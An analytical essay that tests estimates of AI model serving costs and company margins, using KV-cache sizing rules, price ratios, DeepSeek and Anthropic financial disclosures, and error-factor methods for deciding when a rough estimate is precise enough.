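The square-root rule is much closer for four of the five models. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the post chose the constant with most of these models in view, though V3 also fits to within a factor of 2. The exception is DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose cache is a ninth of the size the rule predicts and six times the size Pope's formula predicts, so Pope's formula is slightly closer. The post treats V4 Pro as close to a lower limit, on the grounds that its designers probably gave up some quality to make long contexts cheap, but Google's designers could have done the same.

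If the open models span the realistic range, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have a cache of 7,000 to 130,000 bytes per token. The geometric mean is 30,000, with an error factor of about 4. The post's figure is within this range, and Pope's is about a quarter of the lower bound.

Neither calculation contains a slip large enough to explain the 38-fold gap. The whole disagreement is about the crossing, the context length beyond which reading the cache takes longer than arithmetic. Pope put it at 200,000 tokens, the surcharge threshold in Google's price list. The post worked from model designs instead, and its cache of 63,000 bytes per token puts the crossing at about 5,300 tokens, a 38th of Pope's figure. Part of the gap comes from speculative decoding, because the post assumes that each reading of the cache yields three tokens. Adding that assumption to Pope's formula reduces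 the gap to about 13-fold. The rest is mostly structural error, because evidence from other price lists suggests that a surcharge threshold is a poor guide to the crossing. The gap also depends on model size. Pope's formula grows in proportion to the number of active parameters and the post's only with its square root, so the two differ about tenfold for a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters, the post's guess for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

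Some conclusions hold with either figure. At 500,000 tokens of context, memory is the bottleneck, and a longer conversation costs more to continue. Reading the cache takes 2.5 times as long as the arithmetic by Pope's estimate and about 95 times as long by the post's (before any allowance for speculative decoding).

At 100,000 tokens, the two estimates no longer imply the same bottleneck. On an H100 rented for $2 an hour, reading the cache would cost 3 cents per million output tokens by Pope's estimate and $1.06 by the post's. The arithmetic costs 11 cents, or about half that with 8-bit numbers. A price threshold therefore doesn't give a good enough estimate of the cache to show whether a company makes or loses money on conversations of this length.

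### Ratios between prices

Dividing one price by another from the same list removes some of the unknowns. If a company applies the same markup to input and output, the markup cancels, and so does the rental price of the chips:

output price ÷ input price = output cost ÷ input cost

For Fable 5.2 and all three GPT-6 models, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Both need about the same arithmetic if the context is not too long. Patel and Pope therefore concluded that output costs more because the chips spend most of decode waiting for memory, whereas memory hardly slows prefill. If input cost reflects only arithmetic, a ratio of 5 means that reading from memory takes about five times as long as the arithmetic during decode.

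Ratios are also less sensitive to promotions. Google charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for its Gemini 4 Argon model until November 30, 2026, then doubled both prices the next day. Someone who inferred the model's cost from its price would have doubled their estimate, but the ratio of output price to input price stayed at 5.

Measurements confirm that output takes more machine time than input, though not always five times as much. DeepSeek's nodes processed input five times as fast as output, but more than half of that input came from storage and needed little work. Counting only new input, the ratio was about 2. In the SGLang team's reproduction, LMSYS reports 52,300 input tokens per second for each node, 2.3 times the output speed. The LessWrong post calculates a ratio of 16 for requests that average 500,000 tokens. Because the ratio depends so much on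 context length and stored input, we can't work out the exact balance between memory and arithmetic from a price ratio of 5.

If the markups are similar, a high ratio is evidence that the chips achieve much lower utilisation in decode than in prefill, but it can't prove that memory is the cause. In DeepSeek's service, reading parameters and cache would account for only 6.8 of the 30 cents that a million output tokens cost, and sending data between chips would account for more than that.

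It is hard to check whether the markups are similar. GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input on both. By the square-root rule, a model with a hundredth of the active parameters needs a hundredth of the arithmetic but a tenth of the cache reading. If Luna were that much smaller than Astra, and cache reading dominated the cost of output on both, the ratio of output cost to input cost should be about ten times as high for Luna as for Astra. At least one of the two price ratios would then be a poor guide to costs.

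The discount for stored input has the same weakness. Pope interprets it as the ratio between the cost of retrieving a stored cache and the cost of rebuilding it from the text. Stored input costs a tenth of the normal price at OpenAI, a twentieth for Gemini 4 and a fortieth for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. Anthropic's discount may be larger because it retrieves its caches more cheaply or because it passes on more of the saving.

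Even so, a ratio of prices is safer evidence than a single price, because it depends on the markups being similar, not on knowing how large they are.

### Do companies price close to cost?

Pope argued for trusting prices on the grounds that companies have an incentive to "price close to your costs because otherwise someone could scoop you". This argument should hold best when several companies serve the same open-weight model. It held in Erdil's 2024 comparison, where the fastest hosts of two Llama models charged less than twice the cost of renting the chips. But nobody else can undercut OpenAI on GPT-6 itself, so its customers can only switch to a different model. The LessWrong post puts Anthropic's prices at several times its serving costs.

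Open-weight models can also have large markups. At R1's list prices, DeepSeek's revenue would have been about 6.5 times its costs. The SGLang team's cost of 20 cents per million output tokens was about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model.

For a less efficient company, the same price can be too low to cover costs. Luchen Technology, a Chinese start-up, began selling access to R1 on Huawei chips in early February 2025 and stopped within a month. People close to the company reportedly said the main reason was cost, because outside hosts could not match DeepSeek's efficiency even though DeepSeek had published some of its software (unwire.hk, 2025).

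### Two estimates that DeepSeek's figures tested

Developers rarely disclose a closed model's size later, so estimates of it are hard to check. Thompson, who maintains a long table of model sizes, mentions a few estimates that developers' disclosures later confirmed. Without a count of the misses, these don't show how reliable the method is. DeepSeek's cost disclosure in March 2025 allows a better test, because outsiders had already estimated what its model cost to serve.

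One of them was Luchen's founder, You Yang, who thought selling access to models might be the least profitable AI business in China, according to TMTPost. At R1's price of 16 yuan per million output tokens, a company that produced 100 billion tokens a day would earn 48 million yuan a month. You Yang estimated that it would need about 4,000 machines with H800 chips, far more than that revenue could pay for.

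At the rate DeepSeek later disclosed, which The Decoder also reports, generating 100 billion output tokens a day would take only about 135 nodes, including those that process the input. If You Yang's machines held eight chips each, as DeepSeek's nodes do, the estimate was about 30 times too high.

You Yang objected that DeepSeek's own app and website kept its chips fully busy, whereas a stable service for outside developers needs five times as much capacity in reserve. This objection is reasonable for a small host, and it would reduce the error to about sixfold. Software probably explains much of the rest. DeepSeek's output per node was about 3.5 times what the SGLang team got with the older way of dividing the model among chips. Together, the two factors account for a 17-fold difference, leaving less than a factor of 2 unexplained. You Yang's figure may therefore have been fair for a new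 host using the software available at the time, but it was far too high for DeepSeek.

An outsider who assumed that DeepSeek priced at cost would also have overestimated the cost of a million output tokens, by a factor of about seven. The price was 16 yuan, or about $2.20, while the cost was 30 cents according to DeepSeek's figures. The compute floor of 4 cents was too low by about the same factor.

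But the floor and the price can be useful together, as lower and upper bounds on the cost. Their geometric mean is 30 cents, with an error factor of about 7. The exact match with DeepSeek's cost was luck, but the approach is reasonable as long as the company isn't selling at a loss. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Pope's guess of 100 billion active parameters gives bounds of 11 cents and $12 per million output tokens, and a middle estimate of about $1.15. The upper bound is Google's list price, but the lower bound is only as reliable as the guess about the model's size.

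## Estimates of profit margins, tested against Anthropic's accounts

A list price is an upper bound on a token's cost only if the company isn't selling at a loss, and people disagree about whether AI companies are. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, called anyone who believed that Anthropic was profitable "as crazy as they are". Four weeks later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, wrote that "Anthropic is profitable". According to Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, suggest that each model earns back its development cost, but that the company still loses money because it is already spending more on the next one.

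These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different costs.

### What counts as a cost

People use "the cost" of an AI service for at least five quantities:

- **Marginal cost** is the cost of one more token.
- **Paid serving cost** is the cost of the compute that answers paying customers.
- **Total serving cost** also includes free users.
- **Total compute cost** also includes research and training.
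- **Operating cost** also includes staff, marketing, offices and the other expenses of running the business.

Marginal cost depends on how busy the chips are. If a batch has room for another conversation, the marginal cost is low, because an extra token takes little more than the time needed to read the conversation's cache, and the company pays for the chips either way. By Tully's count, 70% of Anthropic's large compute contracts, by value, are non-cancellable. If every chip is full, the company has to rent more, possibly at short notice and at a higher price.

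The revenue from one more request varies too. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, lists a Claude Pro subscription at $20 a month. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another question within the plan's limits, so Anthropic loses a little money on that question even if the subscription is profitable. A company also loses money on every request from a free user, unless it sells advertising. Any AI company therefore loses money on some requests, but this doesn't show that its service as a whole loses money.

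OpenAI's finances for 2025 show how much free users can affect the margin. Sevilla and colleagues put its revenue at $13.1 billion and its serving cost at about $8.8 billion, including about $4.5 billion for paying users. The margin is 66% if we count only the cost of serving paying users, but 33% if we include free users.

Companies can also move costs between categories. The Information reports that some start-ups classify part of their serving cost as marketing, which raises their gross margin without reducing their losses. One report put OpenAI's marketing costs at $300 million for 2024, but a later one put them at $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and called that nearly double the total for 2024. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that this kind of reclassification explains the discrepancy, and the later figure probably includes compute for free users.

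Training makes an even bigger difference. The table divides Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic's costs in 2025 by its revenue of $4.5 billion.

| Cost | $ billion | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Serving | 2.7 | $0.60 |
| Research and training compute | 4.1 | $0.91 |
| Staff and everything else | 2.9 | $0.64 |
| Total | 9.7 | $2.16 |

Anthropic spent more than $2 for every $1 it earned, even though it served its customers at a profit. In 2024, by contrast, it served them at a loss. The Information put its gross margin for that year at −94%, which means that serving alone cost $1.94 for every dollar of revenue.

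### From chip-hours to a margin

The LessWrong post on very large models estimates margins from first principles. It guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters out of 3 trillion, based on how much compute Anthropic probably had for training and how much memory its servers hold. It also assumes that the model runs on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips at $1.23 an hour. The cost of a million input tokens then follows in three steps:

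- **Arithmetic.** At two FLOP per active parameter, the tokens take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- **Chip time.** A Trainium 2 does 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. At 60% utilisation, the work takes about 1,670 seconds, or 0.46 chip-hours.
- **Dollars.** At $1.23 an hour, that costs $0.57.

For output, the post assumes that memory is the bottleneck:

- **Cache.** By the post's square-root rule, the cache takes 161 kilobytes per token. A conversation with 500,000 tokens, the assumed average, has a cache of about 81 gigabytes.
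- **Bytes per pass.** The post assumes that the parameters fill half the memory and the caches the other half. Each conversation's share of reading the parameters is then another 81 gigabytes, which makes 161 gigabytes per pass.
- **Passes.** With speculative decoding, each pass yields three tokens, so a million tokens take about 333,000 passes and 5.4 × 10¹⁶ bytes.
- **Chip time and dollars.** The chip reads 2.9 terabytes per second, and the post assumes that it sustains 70% of that. The reading takes 7.3 chip-hours and costs $9.00.

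Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.8, so the estimated margins are 89% on input and 64% on output. The overall margin depends on the proportion of each. About 99% of Opus 4.8 tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, are input. The post assumes 98%, with 80% to 95% of that input read from storage and charged at a tenth of the normal price. The table shows the case of a million tokens with 90% of the input from storage.

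| Type of token | Share | Price per million | Cost per million | Revenue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 9.8% | $5.00 | $0.57 | $0.49 | $0.06 |
| Stored input | 88.2% | $0.50 | $0 | $0.44 | $0 |
| Output | 2% | $25.00 | $9.00 | $0.50 | $0.18 |
| Total | 100% | | | $1.43 | $0.24 |

The margin is 83% to 84% for any share of stored input between 80% and 95%. The author guesses that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters and runs on newer Nvidia chips. Costs of $0.79 and $12.50, against prices of $10 and $50, give a margin of 88% to 89%. When readers objected that Anthropic had changed the design of its Opus models, the author recalculated with 400 billion active parameters, and the margin for Opus 4.8 rose only to between 87% and 89%.

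These ranges are narrow because they reflect only the uncertainty about stored input, and the author warns that the overall uncertainty is much greater. We can estimate how much greater. For the cost of output, the error factors might be:

- 4 for the cache rule, judging by the spread among open models
- 3 for the average length of a conversation
- √3 for the number of active parameters, because the cache depends on its square root
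- 1.5 each for the rental price, the achieved bandwidth and the number of tokens per pass

If these errors are independent, the combined error factor is about 7. Output accounts for three-quarters of the cost in the table, so the margin could be anywhere from about 5% to 94%.

The post also treats stored input as free, although it makes up most of the tokens. If retrieving it cost even 5 cents per million tokens, the margin would fall by 3 percentage points. However, the post's average of 500,000 tokens per conversation is probably too high for a model with a limit of a million, and shorter conversations would make output cheaper and raise the margin.

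### Why high margins tolerate errors

Even the bottom of that range is above zero, so the estimate is good enough to suggest that Anthropic does not sell Opus 4.8 below the cost of serving it. This is possible despite such a large error factor because the estimated cost is small compared with revenue:

margin = 1 − cost ÷ revenue

As with any difference, errors in the cost do the most damage when cost and revenue are close.

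| Estimated margin | If the true cost is half the estimate | If it is double | Cost error that would eliminate the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 92.5% | 70% | Factor of 6.7 |
| 50% | 75% | 0% | Factor of 2 |
| 30% | 65% | −40% | Factor of 1.4 |

An analyst who knows the cost only to within a factor of 2 can be confident that a business with an estimated margin of 85% is very profitable to run. If the estimated margin is 50%, the same analyst can't rule out that the business only breaks even.

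This tolerance no longer applies if the analyst uses the margin to calculate a cost. At the same revenue, a margin of 92.5% implies half as much spending on chips as a margin of 85%. The LessWrong post uses margins of 83% to 89% to estimate how much compute Anthropic needs for serving. With annual revenue of $50 billion to $70 billion, the estimate is $5.5 billion to $12 billion. The range of six percentage points in the margin contributes more to that spread than the uncertainty about revenue does.

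### Estimates from company finances

Other analysts start from what a company earns and spends. According to the LessWrong post, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin at over 70% for all serving in April 2026, over 80% for Opus 4.8 sold through the API (the service through which software developers buy tokens) in June, and over 85% for the whole API in July. The post's author suspects that SemiAnalysis compares revenue with the most compute Anthropic could be using to serve customers. If so, the true margins would be higher. The method would also share few inputs with a calculation from chip speeds, so the agreement between the two would be more informative.

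SemiAnalysis sells its financial model to investors. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) describes the model as built "from the bottom-up" by product, price tier and type of customer. The profit figure in the title is a forecast for the third quarter, published in early July.

PitchBook (2026), a provider of data on private companies, estimated a much lower gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, which it said "compute data" implied. This is probably the same data that *The Margin* (thesythesis.ai) gives, which show that Anthropic expected its compute costs to fall from 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter to 56 cents in the second, leaving 44 cents. But this is a gross margin only if the 56 cents include no research or training costs.

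**GPT-5.** Sevilla and colleagues estimated the profit on OpenAI's GPT-5 from press reports about the company's finances. They counted all of OpenAI's revenue between the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, because nobody outside the company could separate GPT-5's revenue from that of other products. The table shows their figures as revised in March 2026.

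| Item | $ billion | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Growth in monthly revenue from $1 billion in July to $1.7 billion in December |
| Serving | 4.3 | The year's serving cost, divided in proportion to revenue, plus $0.2 billion for other equipment and services |
| Staff | 1.2 | 40% of pay and stock awards, the same share as serving has of compute |
| Marketing | 0.5 | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
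| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 | Spending in 2024, increased by 60% to 100% |

Subtracting serving cost from revenue gives a gross margin of about 30%. After the other three costs, but before research spending, OpenAI roughly broke even. A Monte Carlo simulation gave 90% ranges of 25% to 45% for the gross margin and −30% to 10% for the operating margin, which had a median of −5%.

They left out the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft, because they see it as dividing profits, not as a cost of the service. They note that standard accounting would normally count it as a direct cost, which would reduce the gross margin to about 10%.

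Sevilla and colleagues derive the serving cost from a reported margin of 33% for the whole year, so their gross margin is not an independent finding. The more original part of their work compares gross profit with research spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it released GPT-5, but made only about $2 billion in gross profit during the model's four months as its flagship. They conclude that GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost, contrary to what Altman and Amodei suggest about AI models. They admit that research spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. If the other figures stay the same, their conclusion reverses only when less than 40% of those four months' research spending is charged to GPT-5. A share that low isn't absurd, since they expect some of the work to benefit GPT-6 as well.

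### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's prospectus had results through June, and an amendment on November 2 added the third quarter. The first-quarter figures in the table are Sacra's totals for the first nine months minus the second and third quarters.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
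| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating income, $ billion | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that the compute figures include the cost of training new models. Early in 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.50 on compute alone for every dollar of revenue.

Sacra warns that the compute ratio "does not establish a gross margin", but it does give a lower bound on the share of revenue left after paying for the compute that served customers. Serving can't cost more than all compute together, so Anthropic had at least 52% of its revenue left in the second quarter and at least 42% in the third. The real shares must be higher, because the company also did a lot of research and training.

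Fees to cloud companies could weaken the bound. Lorica reports that 48% of revenue in the first half came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If each company kept a fifth of those sales as a fee, and Anthropic counted the fees neither as compute nor as a reduction in revenue, the bound for the second quarter would fall from 52% to about 42%.

Whether the company as a whole makes money depends on the measure. All four of these figures cover the first half of 2026:

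| Measure | $ billion | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | 3.9 | Cash received minus cash paid out in running the business |
| Adjusted operating income | 1.6 | Operating income without stock-based pay and some other non-cash charges |
| Operating income | −0.7 | Revenue minus all operating costs |
| Net income | −80.7 | Also includes the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares |

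Mowshowitz cites the first of these in claiming that Anthropic is profitable. Gruber posted on the last day of the third quarter, in which Anthropic made an operating loss. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) notes that the second quarter was Anthropic's only profitable one in the past seven quarters. But the loss is not evidence that Anthropic sold tokens below cost, since all of its compute was only 58% of revenue.

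The third quarter also shows how quickly margins can change. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term compute. Price cuts for new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. An outsider who uses list prices will miss the contractual discounts and overestimate the margin.

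### The 85% margin

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gave a much higher figure soon after the prospectus came out. The headline does not specify which revenue or which costs the 85% covers. It can't be the margin after all compute costs, because that was 52% in the second quarter. Neither Sacra nor Lorica gives a gross margin in their accounts of the prospectus. Anyone who wants to use the 85% to calculate how much compute goes to serving would need to know what it measures, and that has not been established.

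If the 85% margin covers all revenue, Anthropic spent 15% of its $11.56 billion in second-quarter revenue, or $1.73 billion, on serving its models. That is 31% of its compute spending. But the margin may cover only sales by the token. By Sacra's figures, these made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the other 21%. The table uses those shares to show how the result depends on which sales the margin covers.

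| Coverage of the 85% margin | Serving as a share of second-quarter compute |
|---|---|
| All revenue | 31% |
| Sales by the token, with a 50% margin on subscriptions | 46% |
| Sales by the token, with subscriptions breaking even | 68% |

If the figure also leaves out free users, the share is higher still.

Although 31% is close to the third that Pope assumed under the equal-cost rule, that agreement doesn't support the first reading, because it isn't evidence of how The Information defined a margin. The second and third readings fit SemiAnalysis' claim of over 85% for the API alone. Until someone establishes the definition, 31% is a conditional result and shouldn't be cited as a measurement of Anthropic's serving costs.

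### Which estimates held up

The projections that Epoch AI used for 2025 were close to the actual results. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion, against a projected $4.5 billion. Sacra reports $4.38 billion of compute spending for the first nine months of that year, and Tully's compute ratio for the fourth quarter implies about $3 billion more. The total of about $7.4 billion is slightly above the projected $6.8 billion. Epoch AI took these projections from Anthropic, so no formula of its own could have introduced an error.

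PitchBook's 44% was wrong mainly because of how it defined gross margin. The projection behind it put compute at 71 cents per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, close to the 72 cents in the accounts for all compute, including training. The projection's 56 cents for the second quarter, which leaves the 44%, almost certainly includes training too. The estimate was therefore reasonably close to the actual 52% of revenue left after all compute, but it was too low as a gross margin by an unknown but probably large amount.

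The same projection put operating profit for the second quarter at $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. Revenue turned out 6% higher than projected and costs 2% higher, but profit was 74% higher, because profit is a small difference between revenue and costs, which are both large.

Brookhart and colleagues forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter, but their title doesn't specify which kind of profit. The forecast was wrong for operating profit, because Anthropic made an operating loss, but right for adjusted operating profit, which was about $2.5 billion at a margin of 15%. The $2.0 billion charge for the donation programme is enough to account for the difference between a loss and a profit above $1 billion. Few outsiders could have predicted that charge from chip prices or traffic.

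Anthropic's accounts are evidence against Sevilla and colleagues' suggestion that gross margins of 30% to 40% might be typical of the industry. The suggestion was reasonable in early 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's reported margins for 2025 were both in that range, but by the second quarter Anthropic's margin was above it. The accounts can't be used to test the estimate for GPT-5, which is OpenAI's model.

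Even the companies found their margins hard to predict. The Information reports that OpenAI forecast a gross margin of 46% for 2025 and got 33%, while Anthropic expected 40% after an earlier goal of 50%. Serving therefore cost each of them roughly 1.2 times as much per dollar of revenue as planned, and outsiders, who have less information, should expect errors at least that large.

The API margins of 83% to 89% are harder to judge, because Anthropic does not separate API serving from its other compute. They are consistent with the lower bounds, but a margin of 60% would be too. The LessWrong post's guess that Anthropic uses about as much compute for research and training as for serving allows a stricter test. If the API margins apply to all revenue, serving costs 11% to 17% of revenue, and total compute should cost 22% to 34%. In the accounts, it cost 48% in the second quarter and 58% in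 the third, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

Part of the gap in the third quarter probably comes from an input error. The post uses rental prices for multi-year contracts, but short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion of the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on compute. The post mentions that SpaceX has sold compute to Anthropic and Google at 2.6 to 4 times the normal long-term price. If all the short-term compute was that expensive, Anthropic paid about 1.5 times the long-term price on average, and the estimated margin for Opus 4.8 falls from 84% to about 75%.

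That correction raises predicted compute costs to only 33% to 51% of revenue, still short of 58%. Either research and training use more than half of Anthropic's compute, or Anthropic earns a lower margin on its other sales than on the API. Dylan Patel's account of a leading company that uses 60% of its compute for research and training supports the first explanation. With that split, serving would have cost 19% of revenue in the second quarter and 23% in the third, leaving margins of 81% and 77% on everything Anthropic sold.

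## Deciding whether a rough answer is enough

Estimates of Anthropic's margin are good enough to show that it doesn't serve customers at a loss, but too rough to show how much it spends on serving them. Pope's advice to approximate every input doesn't account for the fact that some questions need more precise answers than others.

### The argument for approximating everything

Pope's stated reason was that the error bars were big anyway. That is only part of an argument. A complete version needs three claims:

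1. Some inputs are uncertain by large factors.
2. Refining the other inputs would therefore hardly improve the answer.
3. The conclusion stays the same anywhere within the error that remains.

Some inputs are that uncertain. To estimate one model's share of a company's traffic, Pope told Patel to make the total "5x smaller or 10x smaller or something like that". But other inputs can seem unknowable only because nobody has looked them up. Pope used 32 active experts for DeepSeek V3, four times the correct number, which DeepSeek had published. An uncertain input may also have no effect on the result. The number of active parameters cancels when Pope sets training costs equal to serving costs, so uncertainty about it doesn't justify carelessness with the other inputs.

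Under the square-root rule, refining inputs other than the worst one gains little only if that input is much less certain than the rest. Suppose one input is known to within a factor of 3 and five others to within a factor of 2. Their product is then known to within a factor of 6.7. Knowing the worst input exactly would reduce that to 4.7, but knowing the other five exactly would reduce it to 3. The rule also fails when the errors all push the same way, and it doesn't cover mistakes such as Pope's misplaced 30%, so the algebra is worth checking even when the inputs are vague.

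Whether the conclusion survives the remaining error depends on the question. An analyst has to check it again for each one.

### Checking an estimate against a threshold

A decision threshold is the value at which a conclusion or choice would change. For someone who wants to know whether a company sells tokens below cost, the threshold is the price. The check compares the distance between the estimate and the threshold T with the estimate's error factor F:

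σ = ln F ÷ 1.645

chance of being on the wrong side = Φ(−|ln(T ÷ estimate)| ÷ σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. The logarithm measures distance as a ratio, so a threshold at twice the estimate is as far away as one at half the estimate.

A cost estimate of $2 per million tokens that is good to a factor of 4 has a σ of 0.84. If the price is $25, then ln(25 ÷ 2) is 2.53, or 3.0 times σ, and the chance that the cost exceeds the price is about 0.1%. If the price is $3, the same estimate gives a logarithm of 0.41, or 0.48 times σ, and the chance rises to about 32%.

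If a threshold is exactly F times the estimate, there is a 5% chance that the true value is above it, whatever the value of F, because F times the estimate is the top of the 90% range. The table gives other cases.

| Threshold ÷ estimate | Error factor 2 | Error factor 4 | Error factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 32% | 39% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 30 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

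Pope estimates that companies overtrain models by a factor of 100 relative to the Chinchilla recommendation, with an error factor of about 10. The check gives a 0.05% chance that companies don't exceed the recommendation at all, but a 20% chance that the factor is 30 or less.

Very small probabilities shouldn't be taken literally. The 0.1% above assumes that the bell curve holds far out in its tail and that the formula omits nothing. If there is even a 2% chance that the formula omits something that makes the true cost ten times higher, the doubt rises from 0.1% to about 0.9%. The threshold can also be uncertain, for instance when it is a list price, which overstates what large customers pay. The threshold then gets its own error factor, which the square-root rule combines with the estimate's.

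How much doubt is acceptable depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the loss is a from acting needlessly and b from failing to act when action is necessary. If the probability that action is necessary is p, the expected loss is a(1 − p) from acting and bp from not acting. Acting is therefore better when p is above a ÷ (a + b). That threshold is 50% if the two losses are equal and about 5% if the loss from failing to act is 20 times as large.

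### When more research is worth the trouble

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard argued that the value of information depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. A fact has value to a decision-maker if learning it could change the decision, and Howard showed how to calculate that value in money.

Suppose a start-up is deciding whether to sign a contract to supply a trillion tokens at $3 per million. It estimates its cost at $2 per million, with an error factor of 4. The mean of that distribution is $2.85, so signing would earn 15 cents per million tokens on average. If the start-up could learn its true cost first, it would sign only when the cost was below $3. Its average profit, counting an unsigned contract as zero, would then be $1.03 per million tokens. The difference of 88 cents per million tokens, or about $880,000 for the whole contract, is the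 most the start-up should pay to find out its cost. At a price of $25, the same calculation gives about 1 cent per million tokens, or $10,000, because learning the cost would almost never change the decision to sign.

A simpler test for which input to research first is to move each one to the end of its range and see whether the conclusion changes. Suppose a training run has an estimated cost of $500 million, the five inputs have the illustrative error factors used earlier, and the question is whether the run cost more than $1 billion. Tripling the active parameters raises the estimate to $1.5 billion, and doubling the training tokens raises it to exactly $1 billion. Increasing the rental price by a factor of 1.5 raises it only to $750 million, so researching that input alone probably won't settle the question.

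The chance that the run cost more than $1 billion starts at 21%. If the analyst determines chip speed, utilisation and rental price exactly, and the estimate stays at $500 million, the chance falls to 19%. Narrowing the uncertainty in active parameters from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5 would reduce it to 13%. The research may also move the estimate, and can leave the analyst less sure than before. The chance that the run cost more than $10 billion is already only about 0.03%, so a decision that depends on that threshold needs no further research.

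Testing one input at a time can miss errors that matter only in combination. Neither an error in rental price nor one in utilisation can bring the cost to $1 billion alone, but if each raises the cost by a factor of 1.5, it comes to $1.1 billion. More generally, Howard pointed out that the value of resolving two uncertainties together can differ from the sum of their separate values.

The best input to refine is the one where an hour of work most reduces the risk of a serious mistake, which isn't always the most uncertain input. Finding out the size of a closed model may be impossible, but looking up a chip's speed takes a minute, so it may be worth doing first even though it improves the estimate only a little.

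### Google's voice-search projection

Google built its first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), because of a rough projection. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Google's engineers had discussed special chips since 2006 but had decided against them, because the few programs that could have used them ran almost for free on spare capacity in Google's data centres. At that point, a new chip would not have been justified even if the demand estimate had been far off.

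According to a 2013 projection, Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day and neural networks recognised their speech. Doing that with ordinary processors would have been very expensive, so Google started a high-priority project aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU.

Any projection of this kind multiplies the number of users, the minutes each one talks, the arithmetic per second of speech and the time a processor takes to do it. Engineers could measure the arithmetic and the processor time on their own machines. The figure of three minutes per user was an assumption about how people would behave, and research in 2013 could not have made it much more reliable.

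That assumption could be very wrong without changing the decision. Jouppi and colleagues don't give the cost of the project. If it was 3% of what the existing data centres had cost, and the new chip eliminated nine-tenths of the extra bill, the project would pay for itself as long as voice search needed at least 3.3% of existing capacity, a thirtieth of the projected amount. With an error factor of 10, there is a 0.8% chance that demand falls short of that, which would mean people talking to their phones for less than six seconds a day. If the project had cost 30% of the data centres instead, the break-even would be a minute a day, and the chance of falling short would be more than 20%.

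Waiting for better data could also have been expensive, because Google would have had to buy ordinary processors if the demand arrived before the chip. The engineers designed, built and deployed the TPU in 15 months. It ran neural networks 15 to 30 times as fast, on average, as the GPUs and conventional processors of the time. By July 2016 its uses included search ranking, translation and the Go program AlphaGo. These uses could have made the chip a good investment even if the voice-search projection was badly wrong, so its success is little evidence that the projection was right.

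### Who uses the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much of the world's AI computing capacity the five best-resourced developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity, which Epoch AI converts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and Elon Musk's xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide, but some were not yet running. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running, or 12 million if it takes six.

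| Group | Share of operating AI compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Cloud companies' own services running OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | Up to 5% |
| The AI labs within Google and Meta | About 15% |
| Total | 35–50% |

Epoch AI concludes that the five together probably used less than half. The estimated range for their total is 35% to 50%, and its geometric midpoint is 42%, only a factor of 1.2 below half. If that is a true 90% range, the conclusion has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance rises to 24% if the error factor is really 1.5. Repeating the claim without "probably" would therefore overstate it.

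A narrower claim in the same article, that OpenAI itself is not the majority user, is much safer. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%, about a quarter of what a majority would require. Even with an error factor of 2, the chance that the claim is wrong is only 0.05%.

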